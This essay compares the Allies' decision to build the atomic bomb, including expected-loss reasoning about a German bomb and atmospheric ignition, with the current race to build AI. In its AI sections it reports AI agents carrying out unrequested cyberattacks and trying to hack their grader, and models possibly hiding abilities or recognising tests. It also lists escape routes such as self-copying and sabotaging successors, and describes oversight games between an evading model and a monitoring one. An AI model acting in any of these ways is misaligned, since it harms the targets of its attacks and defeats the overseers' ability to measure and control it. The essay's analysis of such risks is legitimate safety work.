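The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous, but he did not think it was a good rule in general. He used it for people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their place in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it made sense when there was little or no basis for estimating probabilities, when the cautious choice guaranteed an acceptable result and people cared little about doing better, and when the alternatives could have unacceptable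 results. He later said that the lack of probabilities was the least important of these conditions.

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, defended the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. To defend it, he proposed applying it only where Rawls's conditions hold. In 2006 he added a fourth condition, that the dangers must be realistic. The table applies all four to the bomb.

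| Condition | Summer 1942 | After November 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can give reliable probabilities | True of a German bomb. Less true of ignition, which Bethe had good reason to think very unlikely. | False for Germany, whose chance of a bomb was close to zero. |
| The cautious choice guarantees an acceptable result, and people care little about doing better | False. Holding back might leave Hitler as the only leader with a bomb. | Closer to true, but the war with Japan was still killing thousands of people a week. |
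| The other choice could end in something unacceptable | True if the air could ignite. | True of a later nuclear war, though stopping might not prevent one. |
| The dangers are realistic | True of a German bomb. Doubtful for ignition. | True of an arms race. |

Gardiner's argument does not carry over to the bomb because the Allies had no safe option in 1942. He could argue that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production, which people could live with even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Not building the bomb would have given Hitler a chance of a nuclear monopoly, and nobody could argue that people could live with that.

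The economist John Harsanyi rejected maximin. He argued that people with no idea of the probabilities should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. In 1942, that rule would have put the chance of ignition at one in two. The physicists knew enough about nitrogen to reject that figure, even though they could not have given an exact one.

### Arguments from mere possibility

The philosopher Neil Manson objects to arguments that rely only on the possibility of something terrible, because it is always possible that a precaution will itself cause a catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains his objection by comparing it to a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe for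 that reason.

The atomic bomb is an unusually clear example of how treating every possible catastrophe as decisive leads to contradictory conclusions. By that rule, the Allies should not have built a bomb because it might ignite the air, but should have built one because Hitler might get one. Even the fear of ignition could support building. Heisenberg's group tried to start a reactor without control rods, so German physicists might also have exploded a bomb without properly checking whether it would ignite the air, and perhaps the Allies had to win the war quickly to stop them. This argument is far-fetched, but anyone who follows the rule has no grounds for dismissing it.

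Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, makes a similar complaint about precaution in general. He argues that there are risks on every side, so a rule against all of them forbids everything, including doing nothing. Defenders answer that sensible versions of the precautionary principle cover only serious and credible threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer, but applying it requires at least rough probabilities to work out which danger is greater.

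A minimum standard of evidence is hard to set. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. If Bush had insisted on firm evidence of a German bomb project in 1942, he would not have found any, whether or not Germany had one. But he would have had to prepare for every weapon a German scientist might imagine if he had acted on any possibility.

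Another suggestion, which *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes as one of two possible foundations for such arguments, is to assume that the unknown probabilities are unfavourable. The Allies would then have assumed a high chance of a German bomb when they considered holding back, and a high chance of ignition when they considered building. This would have made both options look worse without showing which was better.

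*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's approach and argues that no single decision rule captures precaution. It looks instead at the various practices people use in navigation. The physicists' repeated checks on whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere were more like those practices than like applying a rule.

### Weighing the chances

A better way to compare the options is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody made this calculation during the war, and the real values are unknown.

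- q is the chance of a German bomb if the Allies hold back.
- r is the chance that a German bomb does its damage even though the Allies build one too. It is lower than q because an Allied bomb might deter Hitler or end the war first.
- i is the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air.
- V is the loss from a Nazi bomb.
- X is the loss from human extinction.
- D is the added harm of bringing nuclear weapons into the world early.

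If the Allies build and explode a bomb, they run the whole risk of ignition, some remaining risk from Germany, and the harm of starting the nuclear age early. If they hold back, Germany may get a bomb, and a German test would carry the same risk of ignition. Leaving out some very small terms, the expected losses are

building: iX + rV + D

holding back: q(iX + V)

Building is better if its expected loss is smaller, which means

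i(1 − q)X + D < (q − r)V

The left side is the danger that building adds, and the right side is how much building reduces the danger from Germany. The factor (1 − q) appears because Allied restraint prevents ignition only if Germany doesn't explode a bomb. This factor would be even smaller if another country was going to explode one later, though the delay would have given physicists time to measure how readily nitrogen fuses.

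Suppose V is 1 and X is 100, so extinction is a hundred times as bad as a Nazi bomb. The table shows the highest value of the left side that the Allies could accept.

| | q | r | Highest acceptable i if D = 0 | Highest acceptable D if i = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious German threat | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0019, or about 1 in 530 | 0.15 |
| A very unlikely German bomb | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

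When the chance of a German bomb falls from one in five to one in a hundred, the acceptable risk of ignition becomes almost twenty times smaller. It would fall to zero if there were no German threat and the bomb had no other use.

The result also depends heavily on X, the number of times worse extinction would be than a Nazi bomb. If a Nazi bomb would have killed about 20 million people, killing everyone alive in 1945 would have been roughly a hundred times as bad. Counting future generations makes X much larger. In the first row of the table, an X of one million would lower the limit on i to about one in five million. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would be right if X were about 62,500.

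Only exploding a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so nobody had to accept that risk in 1942. Compton and Oppenheimer could sensibly leave the decision until later, but by the time of the Trinity test Germany had surrendered, and there was no longer any danger of a German bomb to justify the risk.

The test needed another justification, such as ending the war with Japan sooner. If that saved 200,000 lives on balance, the benefit would be 0.01 on the same scale, and the highest acceptable risk of ignition, i, would be about one in 10,000. The true benefit may have been much smaller, since we don't know how far the bombs caused Japan's surrender. Even on the evidence of 1945, the risk was probably well below one in 10,000, because the Trinity bomb was far too small to cause ignition. But anyone who gives great weight to future generations should have wanted more certainty than that.

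A large enough D defeats the case for building even if the air cannot ignite. Suppose the project brought nuclear weapons forward by five years, and each of those years carried a one in a thousand chance of a nuclear war twenty times as bad as a Nazi bomb. Then

D = 5 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.1

This is below the limit of 0.15 for a serious German threat, so building is still slightly better. If the chance of war were one in a hundred each year, D would be 1, and building would be much worse. If a German bomb was very unlikely, even a D of 0.1 would be ten times the limit.

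The formula also shows a limit to racing, since an Allied bomb could deter Hitler only once it existed. If Germany had built bombs by 1943, as Wigner and Compton feared, an American bomb in 1945 would have come too late to prevent the first attacks, and r would have been close to q. A late bomb could still have ended a German monopoly, but the project could help most if Germany was making progress and still had years to go. The most frightening forecasts were therefore not the best argument for it.

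### What better intelligence was worth

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much the Allies might have gained by knowing more about Germany. With q = 0.2, r = 0.05, D = 0.1 and ignition left out, building has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.2, so the Allies should build.

Now suppose that they could find out beforehand whether Germany was going to succeed. Four times out of five the answer would be no, and they could hold back and lose nothing. One time in five it would be yes, and they would build. Their expected loss would be

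0.05 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.07

The information would cut the expected loss by more than half, from 0.15 to 0.07. The 0.08 reduction comes entirely from not building a bomb in the cases where Germany was never going to have one.

Even an imperfect intelligence report could have changed the answer. Suppose the British evidence lowered q from 0.2 to 0.05 and r in proportion, to 0.0125. The benefit of building would drop to 0.0375, less than D, so the Allies should stop. If D were zero, they should continue despite the same report, because even a 5 per cent chance of a German bomb would be worth guarding against. Groves could reasonably say that the British might be wrong, but to justify continuing on those grounds, he also had to believe that an early bomb would do little harm after the war.

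The Allies could have begun building in 1942, kept working while they searched hard for evidence about Germany's nuclear program, and reconsidered as the evidence came in. In theory, this was better than building regardless of the evidence or waiting for proof before starting.

But information is useful only if somebody is prepared to act on it. Replying to another reader, Belfield agreed that stopping a crash programme is very hard, and probably harder than not starting one. If so, the people who approved the project in 1942 should have allowed for the chance that it would continue after it had lost its purpose, and put much less value on a plan to build now and stop later if they expected that nobody would stop.

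### How much sooner the bomb came

D counts only the harm the Manhattan Project added by bringing nuclear weapons into the world earlier, so it depends on when they would otherwise have been built. D might be tiny if other countries would have built them within a year or two, but it could be enormous if the project brought them forward by decades or if nobody would otherwise have built them.

Walker doubts that the Americans would have paid for the project without the German threat. He concludes that without that threat there would have been no bomb in the summer of 1945 and no arms race immediately afterwards. He also finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort if the Americans had not built and used the bomb. Belfield finds it plausible that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of American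 national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He points out that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all judged that a wartime bomb would cost too much and probably come too late.

Walker is very likely right about 1945. The American government was slow to act even after Einstein's letter and with a world war under way. But some country would probably have built the bomb before long, because the basic physics had been published and more than one country would have wanted the weapon.

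Progress on reactors gives a rough idea of the delay. Even the small German project came fairly close to a working reactor by 1945, so a peacetime laboratory in Britain or America could probably have had one by the late 1940s. Since a reactor produces plutonium, its owners would soon have seen the military use. The Americans took a little over two and a half years from their first reactor to the Trinity test, at wartime speed and enormous cost. A slower programme might have taken three to seven years, which would put the first bomb roughly between 1950 and 1955.

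The project probably hastened nuclear weapons by five to ten years, though this is only a guess. Belfield's estimate of a decade is at the upper end. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up after the war, but its spies had helped it greatly, and it knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Without an American project to copy, it would have needed longer. But American officials had expected the Soviets to take a decade, which is a reason not to assume too long a delay.

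Belfield suggests that a delay might have made the world safer. The early proposals for international control of the bomb failed partly because the Americans lacked interest and partly because Stalin was distrustful. Stalin died in March 1953, and if the bomb had first appeared in the mid-1950s, his successors might have been easier to deal with. The bomb also would not have arrived through a surprise attack on a city, which the Chicago scientists expected to destroy trust between countries.

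But a later bomb might also have been more dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union had other reasons to quarrel in Europe, so they might have raced to build it in the early 1950s, and Stalin might have built it first. Their leaders would not have seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they might have been more willing to use it, perhaps in a war where both sides had several. The war with Japan would also have had to end another way, through an invasion, a blockade or the Soviet attack, and nobody knows whether that would have killed more people or fewer.

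D could therefore have been negative, in which case the early bomb did some good and the argument for building it was stronger than it looked. Roosevelt and Bush could not have known in 1942 how the Cold War would go. But in October 1941 they had already discussed controlling the bomb after the war, so they knew that building it would have consequences long after Hitler was gone. There is no sign that they tried to weigh those consequences against the German threat before they approved the plants.

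## Does the mistaken race with Germany count against racing to build AI?

The mistake about Germany is a good reason to check whether a rival is racing before joining a race. It doesn't show that racing to build AI would be wrong, because the next rival may really be racing. A better objection is that hurrying could make AI more dangerous, whereas hurrying in 1945 could not have made the nitrogen in the atmosphere easier to ignite.

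### The case for racing

The strongest version of the race-to-build argument is as follows. Several countries will soon be able to build superintelligence, and one country's restraint will not stop the others. The first to build it will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage. An authoritarian government would use that advantage to dominate other countries and its own people, so a democracy should build it first.

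The argument depends mostly on the claim about a permanent advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Nuclear-armed countries are fairly safe from one another today because each could retaliate after an attack. If a superintelligent system could find and disable a rival's missiles before launch, its owner would no longer have to fear retaliation.

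Even without proof that China is racing now, advocates of racing can argue, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940, that it may be too late to start by the time proof arrives. They also have better evidence than Frisch and Peierls had that a rival could succeed. Nobody had built a reactor in 1940, while Chinese companies already release models only some months behind the best American ones.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took this view in its 2024 recommendation to Congress. Gibbons notes that in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In an executive order of 24 November 2025, President Trump called the Genesis Mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to CAFE.

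The Genesis Mission is less ambitious than the rhetoric suggests. China-US Focus describes it as a plan to combine government scientific data, the national laboratories' computers and automated experiments for research on subjects such as fusion and semiconductors. A country could do all of that without trying to build superintelligence.

Some advocates have a broader contest in mind. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, warned that China would gain as other countries came to rely less on American technology. The Spectator Australia (2025) defended the Manhattan Project comparison on the grounds that the winner in AI will shape the world everyone lives in. These are reasons to want American companies to do well, but the case for a crash programme needs the much stronger claim that one breakthrough could settle the balance of power.

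### Amodei's case for going slower

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wants democracies to lead in AI but to develop it more slowly than they are now. In 2024 he urged them to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

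Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

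In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to help with an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. Amodei took up the letter's phrase and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined the call within days.

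At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposed a general pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He added that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He has a commercial interest in concluding that Anthropic should keep building, although the slowdown he proposes would cost the company something too.

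### Belfield's warning

Haydn Belfield worries that people who care about AI safety will one day repeat Szilard's mistake. He fears they will become convinced that a dangerous opponent might build AI first, and will help start a race that nobody else is running. *Are you really in a race?* discusses two such false alarms, the German bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps by 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought he was in another desperate race with a totalitarian power. In 1961 an intelligence estimate found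 that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he said he was turning them out "like sausages". Belfield thinks the alarm brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by about five years.

His main lesson is to check that there is a race. He suggests watching where large computing clusters are and how their owners use them, what governments spend, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. In 1942, Flerov inferred that the Americans had a secret project because their leading researchers had stopped publishing.

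Belfield asks people to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. This is too strict, because the atomic scientists were nowhere near that confident that Germany had a large bomb project, and he accepts that they were arguably right to start. A government could instead demand more evidence as the steps become more expensive and harder to undo, so that a modest suspicion would justify research but only strong evidence would justify a crash programme. One reader of the essay suggested another useful rule, that a country in a race should keep checking whether its rival is still racing. The Americans did this badly between 1942 and 1944.

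Belfield also warns people to be careful when officials stress secrecy. The government classified the 1961 missile estimate above Top Secret, so the public went on believing in the gap. Groves's officers similarly kept Rotblat from telling colleagues why he was leaving. Ellsberg later wrote that his security clearances had been his undoing, because he and his colleagues trusted the secret estimates they were allowed to read. Belfield accepts that some secrecy is necessary to keep dangerous knowledge from opponents. But someone who is told that a race is on and that the evidence is secret cannot tell whether the race is real.

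Belfield also advises experts not to give up their power too easily. A reader objected that Szilard and his colleagues had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he had two mistakes in mind. Some experts join the calls for a race because they think it is inevitable and hope to influence it. Others stay in a project after the reason for it has gone and nobody is listening to them. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Bethe opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. By Belfield's account, they lost the argument and then worked on the bomb anyway.

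AI researchers probably have more bargaining power than the physicists did, since several companies compete to hire them and they aren't kept in their jobs by wartime loyalty. The July letter was an attempt to use that power. If AI takes over more of the research, as Amodei expects, companies will need researchers less, and threatening to resign will be less effective.

### False alarms and missed ones

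Another reader made the more serious objection that two hand-picked cases cannot show that people generally exaggerate their rivals. Belfield had based his lessons on two cases in which Americans overestimated an enemy, and had mentioned only in passing that they underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb. He agreed, saying he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake is more common. The table gives the main cases from his essay.

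| Case | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942 | Germany might be a year ahead | It had no industrial bomb project |
| Soviet bomb, after 1945 | It would take about ten years | It took four |
| Soviet bombers, 1954–57 | Hundreds of long-range bombers | Thirty M-4 bombers in 1956 |
| Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | Several hundred by 1961 | Four |
| American biological weapons, 1970s | The Soviets assumed the Americans would break the treaty banning them | The Americans had closed their programme |

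False alarms outnumber missed threats here, but Belfield was collecting false alarms. He gives reasons to expect false alarms to be more common in general, such as that armed forces and weapons companies can get money by exaggerating a threat. This is plausible, though nobody in the discussion had counted a fair sample of cases.

An estimate of what a rival could do predicts what it will do only if the rival has decided to try. In 1945 the Franck Report estimated what a capable country could do with physics that everyone knew, and it was about right on the date of the Soviet bomb because Stalin had decided to build one. Compton and Urey had made much the same kind of estimate about Germany in 1942, but they were wrong because no one there had made that decision.

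### Three ways to lose by racing

Katzke and Futerman make a separate argument, which would apply even if China were racing. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

The first danger is war. If the Chinese government thought an American project was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. It could also steal the technology, and then the Americans would lose their lead. The United States therefore faces a dilemma, because protecting its secrets better gives China more reason to attack.

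Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The Americans might hide their progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and construction. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

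They dismiss the first of these too quickly. A government might race because it expects its rival to see the importance of superintelligence later, and wants to be well ahead by then.

The history of the bomb gives their argument mixed support. The Allies attacked a project they feared when they raided and bombed Vemork, but they were already at war with Germany. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and did not use them to stop the Soviet project. The Soviets relied on spies. So theft looks more likely than a surprise attack between countries at peace. But the American monopoly of 1945 was never going to be permanent, and a government might take greater risks to prevent a permanent one.

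The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe if its owners could not stop it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI can give one side a decisive advantage, its developers are also more likely to lose control of it. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so AI would have to improve extremely fast to give anyone such an advantage. That would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it. A race makes this worse by moving people from research on control to research on capability.

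The last danger is to democracy at home. A few people in a company or a government agency would control a system stronger than the rest of the country, and could use it to seize power. Racing would also require them to build it quickly and in secret, before the public had any say. An American victory might then destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

### A trust dilemma

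Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Many people think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs like these, where higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
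|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| The United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the Americans expect China to race, they should race too, because 1 is better than 0. If they expect China to hold back, they should also hold back, because 10 is much better than 2. Let p be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the Americans, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

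10p > 1 + p

which means p has to be above one in nine. With these numbers, the Americans would need only an 11 per cent chance that China was keeping its word. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The result depends on the value of 2 given to racing alone and winning. That value is low on the assumption that even the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. A government more confident of controlling superintelligence would set it higher. If winning alone were worth 9, the Americans would need a better than even chance that China was holding back to justify holding back themselves. If it were worth 12, they would do better to race whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

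So the model cannot show that restraint is sensible without an estimate of how dangerous winning would be, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also assume that governments want security, not dominance. Someone who thinks China's leaders want to dominate the world, or who wants America to dominate it, will reject that assumption, so their argument works best against people who would race only out of fear.

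Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a frightened government might accept a risk to everyone. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it, whereas Compton had ranked extinction as worse than Nazi rule.

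Verification is another difficulty, because inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is keeping an agreement without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think verification would be fairly easy for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. The second point has become harder to accept since they wrote in December 2024, because companies have kept improving the models they sell and now use them to build better ones. An inspector could easily find a data centre, but would struggle to tell whether its owners were developing next year's product or superintelligence.

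The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections that could have corrected the mistake. This case supports Katzke and Futerman's call for verification, but it counts against their suggestion that two rational governments could largely avoid a race by recognising each other's interests.

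### What is known about China

The Allies knew who Germany's physicists were but could not see their work, whereas anyone can now test a Chinese AI model against an American one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China about two to three months behind the United States, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese open models are three to six months behind, and cites an estimate of around seven months from the research group Epoch AI.

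These figures compare models that companies have released. Laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased ones, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. That uncertainty is still a matter of months, whereas in the summer of 1942 Compton was wrong about whether Germany had a working reactor at all.

China's aims are much harder to judge. Its companies would produce strong models whether the government wanted superintelligence or they only wanted to sell AI, so the models are weak evidence of which is true. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* finds that China's advantage lies in using AI in factories, vehicles, logistics and care for the elderly. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's capabilities.

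The way Chinese companies release their models is some evidence against a secret race. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone could download and run, topped an American coding leaderboard. A government that thought such models were about to decide the balance of power would probably not let companies give them away. R. V. Jones made a similar inference from German physics journals in 1942, and he was right. But a company might publish a model to win customers while its government ran a separate secret project. The government could hide a data centre inside a factory that already used a lot of electricity, which is roughly why Bush gave up looking for German plants.

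On this evidence, China could join a race to superintelligence quickly, but there is little sign that its government has made such a race a national goal. The Allies were in a worse position, since they knew neither Germany's aims nor its progress. But this is little reassurance if the Chinese government could change its mind within a few months without anyone outside noticing.

Washington can also slow China down without speeding up itself. Export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic has supported them. A second article in The Cipher Brief points out that the gap shrank despite the controls, and that even if they slowed the training of new models, they did not stop China from putting AI to wide use. But the gap might have shrunk faster without the controls.

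Chip controls, like the attacks on Norwegian heavy water, are meant to deny a rival a scarce resource, and both show the rival what its opponents think is important. Unlike the attacks, the controls kill nobody, and they could give American companies time to be careful. But they could also help start a race by convincing Chinese leaders that America is trying to win one.

The two governments do talk about AI. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for a summit that centred on AI and chips, according to The Cipher Brief. It evidently produced no agreement to slow down, because in December Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was still urging the United States to seek one.

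Lifland sees a weakness in Amodei's plan. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk from superintelligence very small, and America's lead is nowhere near that long. Amodei's own goal has the same problem. In September he hoped to gain a year or two for safety work without giving up the American lead, but the estimates of that lead run from two to seven months. If American companies lost a year and Chinese ones did not, China would overtake them. The plan could still work if chip controls slowed China too, if Chinese companies depended on copying American advances, or if China agreed to slow down.

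Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume its research but go as slowly as it could without losing. It would need to know what China was doing to follow that advice, so good intelligence matters as much to a cautious policy as to a race.

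### Where the comparison breaks down

Gibbons sees one useful parallel between AI and nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But no government ever released atomic bombs to the public. An AI model may cause harm after its release, when some of its users use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A country that won the race would still have to worry about misuse by its own companies' customers. She thinks the US government needs time to deal with these threats.

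Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects that historical comparisons are comforting. People know that the nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war, so comparing the AI race to it suggests that this one will turn out all right too. He thinks the biggest difference is that private investors are paying for AI. He cites a colleague's remark that the government could have ended the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash, whereas ending the AI boom might cause one.

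Commercial incentives make the history more worrying. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, and it still continued after its original purpose had gone. An AI race would have the same momentum from money already spent and work nearly finished, with added pressure from investors and share prices. Roosevelt could in theory have built the bomb first and reconsidered later, but that plan is harder to believe in for AI. The government also has less control over AI than it had over the bomb. The South China Morning Post describes Washington as having gone from owner to tenant. Truman could have stopped the bomb with an order in 1945, whereas a president today would have to restrain several companies that the government relies on.

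Private companies also have a reason to say there is a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a national commission, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, warned about China in 2021. The commission recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with AI companies. It may have been right about China, but its members' commercial interests, which Szilard and Einstein did not have, are a reason to check.

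AI also has many peaceful uses, so holding back means losing benefits that the bomb did not offer. If AI can cure diseases, as Amodei hopes, a long delay will lead to deaths that it could have prevented. This is a reason to build AI, but only a weak reason to race, since a patient in Ohio can benefit from a drug discovered in Shanghai.

Several critics add that an AI race has no finish line. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) contrasts AI with a nuclear weapon, a single project with a clear end. Asia Society expects rivals to copy each advance, and points out that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A Lowy Institute article accepts that getting the bomb first mattered a great deal during the Second World War, but questions whether coming second mattered as much in the Cold War. Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that if AI can speed up its own development,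 a three-month lead could grow until nobody can catch up. But Katzke and Futerman think AI would be hardest to control if it improved that quickly.

In 1942 the Allies were fighting Germany, and Hitler would very likely have used an atomic bomb if he had had one. The United States and China are at peace, and each can already destroy the other's cities. They therefore have time to negotiate, which Roosevelt and Hitler did not have, and a war caused by the AI race would be a new disaster rather than part of an existing one.

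The difference that matters most is where the danger comes from. A hurried physicist might have made a mistake about whether the air could burn, but hurrying could not change the answer. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it, and he rejected the idea of a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a race increases the risk that everyone runs. Racing is then worthwhile, roughly, only if

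extra chance of losing control × loss if that happens < (q − r) × loss if the rival gets there first

Here q is the chance that the rival gets there first if one's own side takes its time, and r is the chance if it races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control, and that racing would lower the rival's chance of winning from 40 per cent to 20. Racing would then make sense only if it raised the chance of losing control by less than 10 percentage points. If the rival were careless and likely to lose control itself, its victory might be just as bad as one's own side losing control, and the limit would rise to 20 points. If the rival's victory were again half as bad, but the rival were hardly trying and racing lowered its chance only from 5 per cent to 2, the limit would be 1.5 points.

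## Does AI have anything like the ignition calculation?

AI has nothing like the ignition calculation. The closest thing is the argument that present models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which gets less convincing as the models improve. Anyone deciding whether to race needs to know how much racing would raise the chance of losing control of AI, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

### What the physicists had

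Teller had proposed one disaster with one mechanism. For the air to ignite, nitrogen nuclei would have had to fuse fast enough to replace the energy that hot air gives off, so the physicists knew which two quantities to compare. People could lose control of an AI system in many ways. It might copy itself to computers its developers can't reach, hide faults in the code of its successors, or talk people into giving it powers they can't take back. Ruling out one of these would leave the others, along with any that nobody has thought of.

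The physicists also had a theory they could apply at temperatures nobody had reached. They had not measured how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew how nuclei repel each other and how electrons radiate. AI researchers can predict fairly well how much a model's general performance will improve with more data and computing power, but they have no comparable theory for predicting, from how they trained a model, what it will do when nobody is supervising it.

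LA-602 compensated for missing data by exaggerating the danger. An AI developer can try something similar by assuming that a model wants to do harm and asking whether it could. If even a hostile model could not get past the safeguards, its real motives would not matter much. But the developer then has to measure what the model can do, and a model, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently when tested and show less than its full ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

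Finally, people who doubted Teller's idea checked it. Bethe attacked it almost as soon as he heard it, and Breit's group later redid the work from first principles. They weren't independent as an auditor should be, since they all worked for the same government's weapons programme, but they could repeat the calculation and see whether they got the same answer. AI developers have outside reviewers, but those reviewers mostly have to judge whether an argument is persuasive.

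### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to put a number on the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, he and his students propose calling this probability the Compton constant. They point out that regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark told reporters that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it".

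The Compton constant is named for a number that Compton may never have given and that has been repeatedly misquoted. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give his limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the three in a million that Pearl Buck reported. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article about their paper, gives one in three million, as Horgan did.

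The paper does not calculate the constant for any real system. It uses four games in which one AI model, the "Houdini", tries to get away with something and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that supervision would work against a Houdini much stronger than the first Guard.

| Game | What happens | Chance that supervision works |
|---|---|---|
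| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and the Guard decides which is right | 51.7% |
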